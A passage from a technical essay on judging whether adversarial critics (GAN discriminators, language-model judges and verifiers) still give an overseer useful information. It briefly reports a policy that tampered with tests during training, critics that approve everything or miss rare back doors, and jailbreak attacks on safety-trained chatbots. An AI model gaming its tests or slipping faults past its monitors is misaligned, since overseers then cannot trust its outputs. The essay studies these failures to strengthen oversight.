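Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2019), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, tested BigGAN's discriminators on real photographs from ImageNet. The discriminators labelled more than 98 percent of the training photographs "real", but only 50 to 55 percent of the photographs kept out of training. They called the second figure no better than random guessing and concluded that the discriminators had memorised the training set. They didn't consider this a fault, because in their view a discriminator's role is to distil the training data into a useful signal for the generator,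 not to generalise.

*GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?* describes the 50 percent as puzzling. A discriminator that had memorised its training photographs should accept almost none of the new ones, while one that had learned what real photographs look like should accept nearly all of them. The post tentatively suggests that the network behaves erratically on anything unlike the training photographs or the generator's output. A commenter suggested instead that the discriminator learns a fuzzy region around each training photograph, and that this region shrinks as the generator gets closer. The commenter also pointed to BigGAN, which trained stably on a much larger dataset. Its discriminator probably saw each image no more than four or five times, which makes memorisation unlikely.

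Both of BigGAN's test sets contained only real photographs, so accepting 50 percent of them is not necessarily chance performance. Performing at chance means accepting real and generated images equally often. The discriminators' loss approached zero during training, which is possible only if they rejected nearly all generated images. If they accepted 50 percent of new photographs and, say, 2 percent of generated images, they would be right 74 percent of the time on an equal mix, and a "real" verdict would have a likelihood ratio of 25. On this reading, the discriminators wrongly rejected many new photographs, but their verdicts still carried information.

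Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019) prove in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* that a large enough discriminator can label every training image correctly, however good the generator is, because finite samples of real and generated images almost surely have no image in common. They consider this memorisation harmful, arguing that such a discriminator steers the generator toward individual training images and so reduces its diversity. As a remedy, they penalise the discriminator for changing its output steeply between real and generated images. The proof means that an overseer can't treat a discriminator's near-perfect accuracy on training images as evidence that the generator has lost.

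### A fresh critic

An overseer who distrusts a critic can train another one. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a procedure that others had used before them:

1. Freeze the generator and collect equal numbers of generated items and of real items that played no part in its training.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a new classifier on the rest to tell real from generated.
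4. Measure its accuracy on the test items. If the two distributions are identical, the number of correct answers behaves like the number of heads in that many tosses of a fair coin.

If the original critic is at chance and the fresh one is clearly above chance, the original has missed something. Against the untrained generator in the circles-and-squares example, a well-trained fresh critic would be right 65 percent of the time.

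The number of test items needed depends on how far the fresh critic's accuracy is from one half. Call this margin ε and the number of test items n. Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that the probability of detecting the difference, called the power of the test, is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z sets the rate of false alarms. With z = 1.96, a perfect generator would fail the test 5 percent of the time, counting departures from one half in either direction. The table gives the number of test items needed for 80 percent power.

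| Fresh critic's true accuracy | Test items needed |
|---|---|
| 65% | 85 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 50.05% | 7.8 million |

The overseer needs about 20,000 test items to detect an accuracy of 51 percent, or about 15,500 if testing only for accuracy above 50 percent. Training the fresh critic requires additional items.

The last row shows the accuracy of a critic that spots every back door when one in a thousand generated programs has one. Overall accuracy is a poor way to find such a rare fault. Among 5,000 generated programs, about five would have a back door, and the overseer could find them by reading the programs the critic rejects most confidently. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also recommend examining individual verdicts to learn where two distributions differ.

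A fresh critic may also be too accurate to be useful. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained a range of DCGANs on photographs of bedrooms and faces. Fresh critics given raw pixels could tell real images from generated ones almost perfectly for every DCGAN, however good its images looked, because all of them left faint checkerboard patterns. When the critics instead received features from a network trained to recognise objects in natural photographs, the test could rank the generators. The overseer therefore has to decide which differences matter before choosing what the critic sees.

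A result at chance is harder to interpret, because the fresh critic, like the old one, may be too weak or undertrained. The overseer could check this by running the same procedure on an earlier, visibly worse version of the generator. If the fresh critic can't tell that version from the data either, its failure on the final version means little.

### Information left in trained discriminators

Some researchers keep the discriminator after training and use it to improve the generator's output. This would be impossible at an ideal equilibrium, so any improvement is evidence that training did not reach one. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) filters generated images with the ratio D(x)/(1 − D(x)), which equals p_data(x)/p_g(x) when the discriminator is optimal. It keeps each image with a probability proportional to this ratio, scaled so that the image with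 the highest ratio is always kept.

Suppose a generator makes 70 percent circles and 30 percent squares, while the data contain 80 percent circles and 20 percent squares. The ratio of data frequency to generator frequency is 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 for a circle and 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 for a square. The filter keeps images in proportion to this ratio, so it keeps every circle and 58 percent of the squares. Of 100 generated images, 70 circles and 17.5 squares remain on average, which gives 80 percent circles, as in the data. At equilibrium the ratio would be 1 for every image, so the filter would keep them all.

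Azadi and colleagues first tried the method on points drawn from 25 clusters in a plane. The filter raised the share of generated points close to a cluster from 70 to 90 percent without losing any clusters. They then applied it to a GAN trained on ImageNet and measured the results in two ways:

- The Inception Score is higher when a separate image classifier can assign each image to a definite category and the images cover many categories. It rose from 62.36 to 76.08.
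- The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares the classifier's internal features for real and generated images, and lower is better. It fell from 14.79 to 13.57.

The Inception Score rose by 22 percent, but it doesn't compare the generated images with real ones, and a filter can raise it just by discarding images that are hard to recognise. FID, which does compare them, improved by only 8 percent.

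The ImageNet result is also less direct evidence about the discriminator's own output. This GAN's discriminator did not output probabilities, so Azadi and colleagues added a layer on top and trained it on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. The experiment therefore shows that the discriminator's internal features contained usable information, which is possible even if its output is constant. Mao, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?*, point out that the final layer can ignore most of the directions in which the features vary.

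Azadi and colleagues suggest several reasons why the generator had not already used this information. Recognising that a distribution is slightly wrong may be easier for a network than producing the right one, and developers may stop training early to save computation. Both networks also have limited capacity, unlike those in the ideal contest.

### The duality gap

The duality gap measures how far a generator and discriminator are from equilibrium. Grnarova and colleagues, in *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs*, define it as

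gap(G, D) = max over D′ of V(G, D′) − min over G′ of V(G′, D),

where V is the discriminator's average score. The maximum is what the best discriminator would score against the current generator, and the minimum is what the current discriminator would score against the generator that does best against it.

For example, a discriminator might output one half for every item. The gap is 0.101 if the generator is the untrained one from the circles-and-squares example, and zero if the generator has matched the data. We can therefore use the gap to distinguish the two cases, even though the discriminator's verdicts are the same in both.

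To estimate the gap, Grnarova and colleagues copy both networks, train each copy for a fixed number of steps against the other network's frozen original, and compare the resulting scores. They divide the data into three parts, one for training the GAN, one for training the copies and one for computing the scores. Without the split, memorisation could pass for a real improvement. For instance, when Brock and colleagues froze BigGAN's generator and kept training its discriminator, the discriminator's loss continued to fall toward zero. The loss would fall whether the discriminator was learning real differences or memorising more of the training set.

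In one experiment, a GAN trained on handwritten digits settled into producing only one digit. The gap stayed level, as it would in a successful run, but well above zero. In another, a GAN without regularisation had a small, stable gap for about 40,000 steps, which then began to rise as the generator collapsed.

Grnarova and colleagues also compared four GANs trained on CIFAR-10. Spectral normalisation and gradient penalties both limit how steeply the discriminator's output can change.

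| GAN | FID | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN with spectral normalisation | 22.25 | 0.21 |
| The same with a gradient penalty | 23.46 | 0.23 |
| Original GAN | 28.65 | 2.36 |
| Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty | 72.23 | 4.53 |

The two measures rank the GANs in the same order, and the gap needs neither labelled data nor a pretrained classifier. But for the original GAN without either limit, the gap's correlation with FID was only 0.32, compared with 0.88 for the gap's first term, which depends only on the generator. Grnarova and colleagues suspect that the generator was improving while the discriminator got worse. An overseer should look at the first term separately, because a large gap can come from a bad critic as well as a bad generator.

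An estimated gap of zero can also be misleading. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, point out that the exact gap is intractable to compute, so it is usually estimated by training copies of the already trained networks further. If training has stalled where small changes in the parameters barely affect the score, the copies stall there too, and the estimate is close to zero even if a larger change would help one of the players. They propose adding a little random noise to each copy's parameters before training it, which usually lets it escape.

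A positive gap, however, doesn't prove that the generator is bad. In *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021), Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan repeated Farnia and Ozdaglar's test on CIFAR-10 and again found that a generator producing realistic images could still improve its score against a frozen discriminator. They therefore propose a version of the gap that lets the discriminator adjust slightly when the generator changes, so that improvements that rely on a frozen discriminator count for less.

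### Old outputs as a test for forgetting

An overseer who has saved the generator's earlier outputs can check whether the critic still classifies them as generated. In *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018), Liang, Li and colleagues saved sets of 70,000 generated digits at regular intervals while training a DCGAN. They then trained a single new discriminator on the sets one after another, without returning to earlier ones. After training on each new set, it classified a much smaller share of the previous set as generated. However, they trained this discriminator to convergence on each set, whereas ordinary GAN training alternates small updates to the generator and discriminator.

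Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, observed forgetting during ordinary training. Their real data were points in eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator produced points in only one small region at a time. The discriminator learned to reject that region, the generator moved to another, and the discriminator forgot the first. By step 3,500 it was classifying the generated points from step 3,000 as real, and the generator kept circling indefinitely.

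In that run, the old outputs prove that the contest was not at equilibrium. If the critic scores an earlier generator's output above the current generator's, the generator could gain by going back to the earlier version. An overseer could run this check on every saved version of the generator. Grnarova and colleagues tried a similar shortcut for the duality gap, choosing each player's strongest opponent from saved versions. But passing such a check shows only that no saved version would do better, and a stronger opponent may never have appeared during training.

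A discriminator can fail to reject old outputs without having forgotten anything. If an earlier generator made only squares, a discriminator at equilibrium would correctly give each of those squares one half, because squares occur in the data. More useful probes have faults that no real item has, such as the malformed digits from early in training. But a discriminator may have forgotten such faults and still be at equilibrium, because they appear in neither the data nor the current generator's output, like the triangles in the earlier example. Its constant output would then correctly reflect equilibrium, but the overseer could not rely on the discriminator to detect the faults if they came back.

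Several methods reduce forgetting. Liang and colleagues penalised changes to the parameters that mattered most for recognising earlier outputs. This lowered a DCGAN's FID on CIFAR-10 from 41.44 to 34.84, although the discriminator in their sequential test still forgot somewhat. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) also lists gradient penalties and momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Developers can also mix old outputs into the critic's training batches, as some do for language models.

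### Planted flaws

Old outputs contain only faults that the generator once had. The overseer can test the critic on other faults by putting a known flaw into a real item and seeing whether the critic objects.

Thanh-Tung and Tran ran a similar test with noise. They added increasing amounts of a fixed random pattern to a real image and recorded the discriminator's score at each noise level. A good discriminator should score the clean image highest. On CelebA, a DCGAN's discriminator did so for many of the photographs, but on CIFAR-10 it could not tell real images from noisy ones. At one point in training, its score rose almost steadily as the noise increased, and at another it fell almost steadily. A test with a single noisy image could therefore have made this discriminator look sound at one time and broken at another. On handwritten digits, a simpler discriminator showed the same reversal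 between training steps 100,000 and 200,000.

Grnarova and colleagues distorted real images with noise, blur and swirls. They also removed whole categories of images or added ones that did not belong. The first term of the duality gap responded to all the changes. But they computed it by training a discriminator against the altered images, so the experiment shows that the measure can detect such flaws but doesn't show whether a GAN's existing discriminator would.

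Catching a planted flaw can be strong evidence that a critic is beaten rather than broken. In the example at the start of this section, constant output raised the probability of equilibrium to 71 percent, or odds of 5 to 2. Suppose that the critic is sound in every run at equilibrium and broken in the failed runs that look the same. If a sound critic catches the planted flaw 90 percent of the time and a broken one 10 percent, a catch multiplies the odds by 9 to 45 to 2, which raises the probability of equilibrium to about 96 percent. A miss divides the original odds by 9, which lowers the probability to 22 percent.

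In practice, the overseer would have to measure these catch rates. For a GAN's discriminator, 90 percent may be too optimistic, because even at equilibrium it may not reject images that neither source produces. The overseer also has to include unaltered items, since a critic that rejected everything would catch every flaw. A second catch of the same kind doesn't multiply the odds by 9 again. It adds little evidence, because a critic that rejects one noisy photograph will probably reject the next.

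The 96 percent also applies only to flaws like the planted one. A critic that reliably flags noise may be unable to detect a hand with six fingers. To test for that, an overseer has to think of the flaw in advance and plant it too.

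## Language-model critics trained against the writer

A language-model critic can write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, which can be a probability, a comparison or a named flaw. Cai and colleagues built RARO, which sets such a critic against a policy on tasks where no program can check the answers. RARO needs only questions and expert answers. The policy writes its reasoning and then an answer, and the critic tries to tell the policy's answers from the expert's.

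RARO was tested with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on three tasks: Countdown puzzles (combining four numbers to make 24), DeepMath (a collection of mathematics problems), and writing poems to a prompt. Programs can check the answers to the first two, but RARO's training never used such checks.

### Why a critic of single answers ends up guessing

In the simplest version, the critic reads one question and one answer and labels the answer "expert" or "policy". It gets a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. The policy gets a reward of 1 whenever the critic labels its answer "expert".

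Once the policy matches the expert, the critic's average reward is one half whatever strategy it uses, so it can do no better than guessing at random. It also stops learning, because each update makes it more likely to output "expert" for expert answers and less likely to do so for the policy's, and these effects cancel on average when both sets of answers have the same distribution.

The random rewards then disrupt the policy's training. RARO samples 16 answers to each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If all 16 are as good as the expert's, about eight will earn 1 by chance, and training will make those eight more likely although they are no better than the rest. These effects average out over many questions, but they make every update noisier. On DeepMath, the policy's reward varied much more with this critic than with the final version, and the 1.5B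 model's accuracy was 36.9 percent, compared with 41.3 percent with the final version.

### A label for "cannot tell"

In the final version, the critic receives the expert's answer and the policy's answer together, unlabeled. It can identify one as the expert's or output "tie". The table gives the rewards for Countdown and DeepMath.

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
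| Names the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Names the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| "Tie" | 0.55 | 0.6 |

If the critic's better guess is right with probability p, naming an answer earns p on average, while "tie" always earns 0.55. The critic should therefore output "tie" whenever p is below 0.55. When the policy matches the expert, p is 0.5 for every pair, so the critic's best strategy is to always output "tie".

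Without the tie label, a critic that could not tell the answers apart would have to pick one at random, and an overseer who read "answer 2" could not distinguish the guess from a confident judgement. From a tie, the overseer learns only that the critic does not know which answer is the expert's. The label also makes the policy's training steadier. If all 16 answers tie, each earns a reward of 0.6, so none is above average and the policy doesn't change.

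The best critic may output "tie" every time even if the generator doesn't match the real data perfectly. In the circles-and-squares example, where 80 percent of real images are circles, suppose the critic sees one real and one generated image. If the generator makes 70 percent circles, 38 percent of pairs contain one circle and one square, and the circle is the real image in 63 percent of these mixed pairs. The best critic picks the circle as real in mixed pairs and outputs "tie" for the rest. If the generator makes 78 percent circles, the circle is real in only 53 percent of mixed pairs, so the best critic outputs "tie" every time.

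For poems, Cai and colleagues set the critic's reward for declaring a tie at 0.5. A critic that cannot tell two poems apart then earns the same on average by guessing as by declaring a tie, so random guesses that look like judgments can persist at equilibrium.

### What the ties meant in training

After about 150 training steps, the critic's share of ties settled at around 70 percent. Cai and colleagues report this figure alongside experiments in which they trained the 1.5B model on DeepMath with one component removed at a time:

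| Component removed | Accuracy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | The policy improved steadily |
| The "tie" label | 38.6% | The critic had to name an answer |
| The side-by-side comparison | 36.9% | The policy's reward varied widely |
| The critic's reasoning | 35.9% | The critic always output "tie" |
| The replay of old answers | 35.4% | The critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, then the critic defaulted to "tie" |

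Each accuracy has a standard deviation of nearly 2 percentage points, so the 2.7-point drop without the "tie" label could be due to chance. The exact tie reward seems to matter little, since values of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.60 gave validation accuracies between 40.7 and 42.0 percent.

The critic failed in both runs that ended in constant ties. In one run, the critic could not reason and so could not tell good answers from bad ones. Every answer then earned the policy a reward of 0.6, which left the policy nothing to learn from. The other run had no replay. In full RARO, replay means that half of the critic's training pairs contain answers from earlier in training. Without it, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect, until the critic stopped distinguishing the answers. An overseer who took constant ties as a sign of equilibrium would have picked out the two least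 accurate policies in the table.

Even the 70 percent figure probably includes many ties between a right answer and a wrong one. The expert answers in DeepMath are the reference solutions, so if the policy solved 41 percent of the problems, at most 41 percent of pairs contained two correct answers. At least 29 percent of all pairs were then ties in which the policy was wrong. The estimate is rough because the accuracy comes from test problems and the tie rate from training. Such ties are plausible, though, because checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem from scratch, which a 1.5B critic frequently cannot do.

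A critic can also fail by approving everything. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes an "always-yes collapse" in systems where one model both writes responses and checks them against a list of requirements. The model tends to be overconfident about the kind of response it readily writes, and when both roles share an objective, it can raise its reward by checking more leniently instead of writing better. RARO also uses one model for both roles, but it rewards the critic separately for being right. Using two separate models instead lowered RARO's accuracy to 39.4 percent.

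### Outside measures of the same models

Cai and colleagues also used the trained critic to choose among the policy's answers. The 7B policy wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, and the critic compared them in a knockout tournament, judging each pair four times. Accuracy rose from 57.8 percent for a single answer to 68.4 percent for the tournament winner. If the policy had matched the expert, all 16 answers would have been correct and selection could not have helped. As with the filtered GAN images, the improvement is evidence that training had not reached equilibrium and that the critic's verdicts still carried information.

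For poems, however, GPT-5, acting as an outside judge, preferred the 7B model's poem to the expert's in 25.0 percent of comparisons both with and without the tournament. The average quality score rose slightly with the tournament, from 77.3 to 79.2 out of 100. This critic's choices therefore carried little information about which poems could beat the expert's.

But the 25 percent also shows that the contest was far from the ideal equilibrium, since a critic that always named the poem GPT-5 preferred as the expert's would be right 75 percent of the time. During training on poems, both players' rewards oscillated, and the critic preferred very different poems at different steps. Cai and colleagues say they could not easily extract a stable set of criteria from its written explanations. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a detailed explanation describes a fixed standard.

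### Critic accuracy over training

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" using the teacher's text but not its internal probabilities. A discriminator learned to score the teacher's response to each prompt above the student's, and its score for the student's response was the student's reward. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tracked how accurate this kind of discriminator was on the student's latest responses. With the original method, accuracy fell below chance six times during training.

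When its accuracy fell below chance, the discriminator scored the student's responses above the teacher's more than half the time. At equilibrium the accuracy would stay at 50 percent, but during such a dip an overseer could do better than chance by reversing the discriminator's verdicts. The student had probably changed faster than the discriminator could adapt.

Ma and colleagues replaced half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training. The number of dips fell to one, and the students' win rate rose by 1 to 2 percentage points, averaged over several judges and test sets.

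Replay also changes what an ideal critic would output. For a given prompt, Ma and colleagues show that the optimal score for a response x is

log [ p_teacher(x) / p_neg(x) ] + constant,

where p_neg is the distribution of the student responses used to train the discriminator. If these all come from the current student, the score is the same for every response once the student matches the teacher. With replay it need not be. Suppose the teacher and the current student both produce 80 percent circles, but half of the training examples come from an older student that produced 50 percent. Circles then make up 65 percent of the student examples, and the optimal scores are log(0.8/0.65) = 0.21 for a circle and log(0.2/0.35) = −0.56 for a square.

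These scores reflect only how the teacher differs from the mix of old and new students. They still cannot show whether a new image came from the teacher or the student, because both produce the same images equally often. An overseer therefore can't conclude from varied scores alone that the student has failed to match the teacher. The unequal scores would also push the student to produce too many circles for a while. Ma and colleagues keep only recent comparisons, so this effect fades as the student settles, whereas RARO's replay buffer keeps every past answer.

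High accuracy can be just as hard to interpret. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a generator to write reasoning that leads to a given answer, in the style of the Qwen language models. A critic learned to tell the generated reasoning from Qwen's own. When the critic was smaller than the generator, it learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps. It scored well even on held-out pairs, but the generator learned nothing from it. Wang then used a critic at least as large as the generator and stopped its initial training once it rated Qwen's reasoning at least 0.2 above the generator's.

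After five rounds of adversarial training, an outside model judged how likely each piece of reasoning was to be genuine. Generated reasoning averaged 0.68, up from 0.54 before training, while real reasoning averaged 0.66. When the critic picked the best of four generated candidates, the average rose to 0.82. A flat critic would have picked at random and left it at 0.68, so this critic's scores still carried information about the judge's ratings. But selection also moved the average further from that of real reasoning, because it favoured the most typical-looking candidates. The judge rated only whether the reasoning looked genuine, not whether it was correct.

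Damani and colleagues found that a discriminator reading whole stories relied heavily on length as a shortcut, and the policy's stories swung between long and short as it adapted to the discriminator. Training became more stable when the discriminator saw only short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone.

Their arithmetic puzzles show how a critic can react to a fault without measuring it. Tampering with the test briefly became more common around step 30, then fell. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator had learned to associate frequent tampering with the policy. By the end, the policy tampered in about 1 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent of the demonstrations. An optimal discriminator would then have given a tampered answer a probability of roughly 0.9 of being a demonstration, because tampering was now much more common in the demonstrations.

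Research on robot training also suggests that the critic's accuracy is a poor measure of progress. In *TAD* (2026), a discriminator that compared a student robot's behaviour with a teacher's was about 99.8 percent accurate within a few steps, and the student succeeded in 25.4 percent of its attempts. Weaker training kept the discriminator's accuracy between 70 and 80 percent, but the student still succeeded only about 26 percent of the time.

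### A critic that has to name a flaw

The critic in *RLAC* names one requirement that the output probably fails, and a validator checks the claim. The aim is an output that meets every requirement, but a program may have to handle an endless number of possible inputs, so nobody can check them all. *RLAC* therefore trains the two models on

max over generators, min over critics, of the average of R(s, a, c),

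where s is the prompt, a the output and c the requirement that the critic names. R is 1 if the output meets the requirement and 0 if it fails. A critic that always finds a failed requirement when there is one makes R equal to 1 only for flawless outputs, so checking its single choice is as good as checking everything.

For biographies, the critic identifies a sentence and states the false claim in it. The validator confirms that the sentence makes this claim, then checks the claim against Wikipedia. For programs, the critic supplies an input, and the validator compares the program's output with that of a reference program.

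With an 8-billion-parameter generator writing eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3 to 88.9 percent. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7 percent and needed 5.7 times as many checks. On programming benchmarks, the average score rose from 50.8 to 53.2 for one starting model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another. Training used about 192,000 test runs, while a method that ran a fixed set of tests on every program used 7.86 million.

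*RLAC* also compares the trained critic with a frozen one. On programs, the share of the frozen critic's test inputs that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39 percent. On biographies, about 81 percent of the statements that the frozen critic called errors were correct by round 16, compared with about 60 percent for the trained critic.

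In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, the two generators had nearly the same error rate, 17.5 percent of facts with the frozen critic and 18.3 percent with the trained one. An overseer would therefore be wrong to take the frozen critic's failures as a sign that its generator made fewer mistakes. If these rates also held during training, the frozen critic's 19 percent success rate was about what naming facts at random would have achieved, while the trained critic did more than twice as well as chance. The generator trained against the frozen critic also included fewer correct facts, 17.8 per biography compared with 21.6.

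### What "no valid flaw found" means at equilibrium

At an ideal equilibrium, the critic in *RLAC* finds a flaw in every flawed output. If the generator cannot avoid errors in 30 percent of its biographies, the validator confirms a flaw in exactly those 30 percent. Each result then shows whether the biography contains an error, which removes all 0.88 bits of uncertainty. But in a GAN, the ideal critic's output is informative only if the generator's distribution differs from the data.

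If the generator makes no errors, every claim the critic makes is false, so the validator rejects them all and the critic earns 0 whatever it names. The results no longer carry information, but only because the overseer already knows that every biography is sound. Without the validator, the critic's claims would be misleading, because its instructions require it to name exactly one error and give it no way to report that there is none.

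When a real critic fails to find an error, how informative that is depends on how often the critic finds errors that exist. Suppose again that 30 of 100 biographies contain an error. If the critic finds a real error in 80 percent of the flawed biographies, it misses 6, and 76 biographies have no confirmed error. The probability that a given biography among those 76 contains an error is 6 out of 76, or 8 percent. If the critic finds errors in only 20 percent of the flawed biographies, the probability is 24 out of 94, or 26 percent, which is only slightly below the original 30 percent.

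The validator also has limits. When *RLAC* replaced the validator's results with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7 percent, below the untrained model's 61.9 percent. The language model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote the reference programs, which passed 99.7 percent of the original tests, but some of those tests were wrong. The same model was one of the two starting generators, so a mistake it made in both roles could go unnoticed.

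### An equilibrium theorem for safety training

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a similar contest to train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. One model plays both attacker and defender. It rewrites a request to provoke a harmful reply or an unnecessary refusal, then responds to the rewritten request. A separate judge model scores the exchange.

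Their theorem states that at equilibrium the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe, as the judge defines safety. It assumes that an unsafe reply earns the defender −1, a safe reply earns at least 0, and a refusal earns exactly 0. The attacker's payoff is the opposite of the defender's. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt gets an unsafe reply.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. Since the attacker cannot gain by switching, the defender must already be earning −1.
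3. The defender could refuse everything and earn 0, so it would gain by switching. The pair was therefore not at equilibrium.

The guarantee covers prompts that the attacker never sends, because the attacker could switch to any of them. This is stronger than the guarantee for an ideal GAN, where the discriminator's answer is undetermined for items that neither source produces. But the proof assumes a fixed reply to each prompt, while language models usually sample their replies. For sampled replies, the same argument shows only that the average reward for each prompt is not negative. It does not rule out a defender that gives a harmful reply to some prompt 10 percent of the time and otherwise earns 0.5, for an average of 0.35.

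Liu and colleagues also note that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches one, and that it covers only the zero-sum safety score. Training added rewards for using the right format and for preserving the original request's intent. They interpret these rewards as restrictions on what each player may do, in which case the guarantee covers only attackers that obey the restrictions. Because training penalises violations instead of forbidding them, the guarantee then holds only approximately.

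During training, the defender came to reply harmlessly to its own attacker nearly 100 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues then tested three of the trained models against outside attacks. X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 62 to 80 percent of the time, down from 76 to 88 percent before training. PAIR, which repeatedly refines a single prompt, succeeded 11 to 19 percent of the time, down from 22 to 31 percent. The attacker in training could send only one message per contest, so its failures gave no evidence about multi-turn attacks. Its messages also lacked variety. Measured against a list of 35 known tactics, they were only as varied as if it had used 4.6 of them equally often.

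## Contests whose verdicts stay informative

How much an overseer can learn from a critic depends partly on whose interests conflict. A critic's messages may be worthless to the overseer if the two are opponents, but a critic can oppose the generator without opposing the overseer.

### Messages without evidence

Economists call a message **cheap talk** if it costs nothing to send and nobody can check it. Suppose a sender knows some fact, a receiver acts on the sender's message, and each gains only what the other loses. A message that helped the receiver would hurt the sender, who would then send a different one. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) states that every equilibrium of such a game gives each player the same payoff as "babbling", where the messages are unrelated to the fact.

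A sender and a receiver whose interests partly align can communicate some information. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the truth. Suppose an item's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to estimate it accurately, and the sender wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. The sender can credibly report only whether the quality is above or below 0.3, so the receiver estimates 0.65 or 0.15. The cutoff is 0.3 because at that quality the sender would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both. If the sender wanted the estimate to be 0.25 too high, no informative report would be credible.

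The overseer of a GAN is outside the contest, like the onlooker who profited from the poker bet. But a critic that isn't the overseer's opponent may still have no reason to be honest. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants to sell one and doesn't care which. Truthfully saying which is better raises the probability of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. But a buyer who believed the message would be just as likely to buy if the seller named the worse good, so the seller is honest only because it is indifferent between the two messages.

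Barton (2026) proves in *(Ab)using Indifference* that informative equilibria that rely on the sender's indifference disappear when senders have even slight private preferences. A seller who earns a cent more on one good will always recommend that one. The result does not apply if the fact being reported affects the sender's own payoff or helps the sender predict what others will do. A critic that earns the same reward for every label is in the seller's position, because any small bias left over from training could determine its labels. For its verdicts to stay informative, its reward has to depend on whether they are right.

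### Rivals with evidence

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between parties with verifiable information will bring out all the relevant facts. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, because such a decision maker can treat missing evidence as a bad sign. Without that sophistication and knowledge, competition is not generally enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

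*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises a condition from earlier work: if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known, full disclosure is the only equilibrium. A generator and a critic can meet this condition because the critic wants the overseer to know when an output is flawed, and the generator wants the overseer to know when it is sound. Both must also be able to prove what they want known.

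It is often impossible to prove that a claim is sound, but the ability to refute false claims can replace such proof. The following courtroom example adapts one from *Language and Economics* (Lipman, 2002). A judge must set damages at a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and both parties know the right amount. The plaintiff wants a high award but has no evidence. The defendant wants a low one and can refute any wrong number, but cannot prove directly which number is right. If the judge hears only two pieces of evidence from the defendant, as many as 998 amounts remain possible.

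Suppose the judge instead asks the plaintiff for a number and then lets the defendant respond. The judge awards 1 if the defendant disproves the number, and the number itself otherwise. The plaintiff can do no better than tell the truth, so the judge always awards the right amount.

At this equilibrium the defendant never disproves anything, just as the announced inspections never find a violation. All the information is in the plaintiff's claim, which is reliable because the defendant could refute a false one. If the defendant could not disprove certain wrong numbers, the plaintiff would name the highest of them whenever it exceeded the true amount.

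Lipman and Seppi, in *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, showed that very limited evidence can be enough for full disclosure. In the version Lipman describes, the observer believes the latest properly supported claim until somebody refutes it. This works if, for any two conclusions, at least one debater prefers the first and at least one prefers the second, and if there is evidence that separates the truth from any false claim still standing. The observer doesn't need to know which debater prefers which conclusion.

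Competition can also reduce disclosure. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20 percent chance of working well for a given customer. Half the customers always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy only if the chance exceeds 50 percent. Each company can publish a test that shows who would benefit from its own drug. If neither publishes, each sells to 25 percent of customers, and if both publish, each sells to 34 percent. But a company that publishes alone sells to 20 percent while its rival sells to 40 percent, so neither publishes. If each could also test the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. A critic therefore needs access to the generator's output and the means to test it. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no party can hide the others' information among useless messages, but a model that writes very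 long arguments might do this.

### Provers and verifiers

In a **prover-verifier game**, the generator is a prover that tries to get its answer accepted, and the critic is a weaker verifier rewarded for judging correctly. A GAN's fakes can become indistinguishable from real data, but presenting a wrong answer persuasively doesn't make it right.

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover always argued that there was one. It learned to send the coordinates of a plus sign if the image had one and of the most convincing patch if it didn't. The verifier learned to check that location and accept only a real plus sign.

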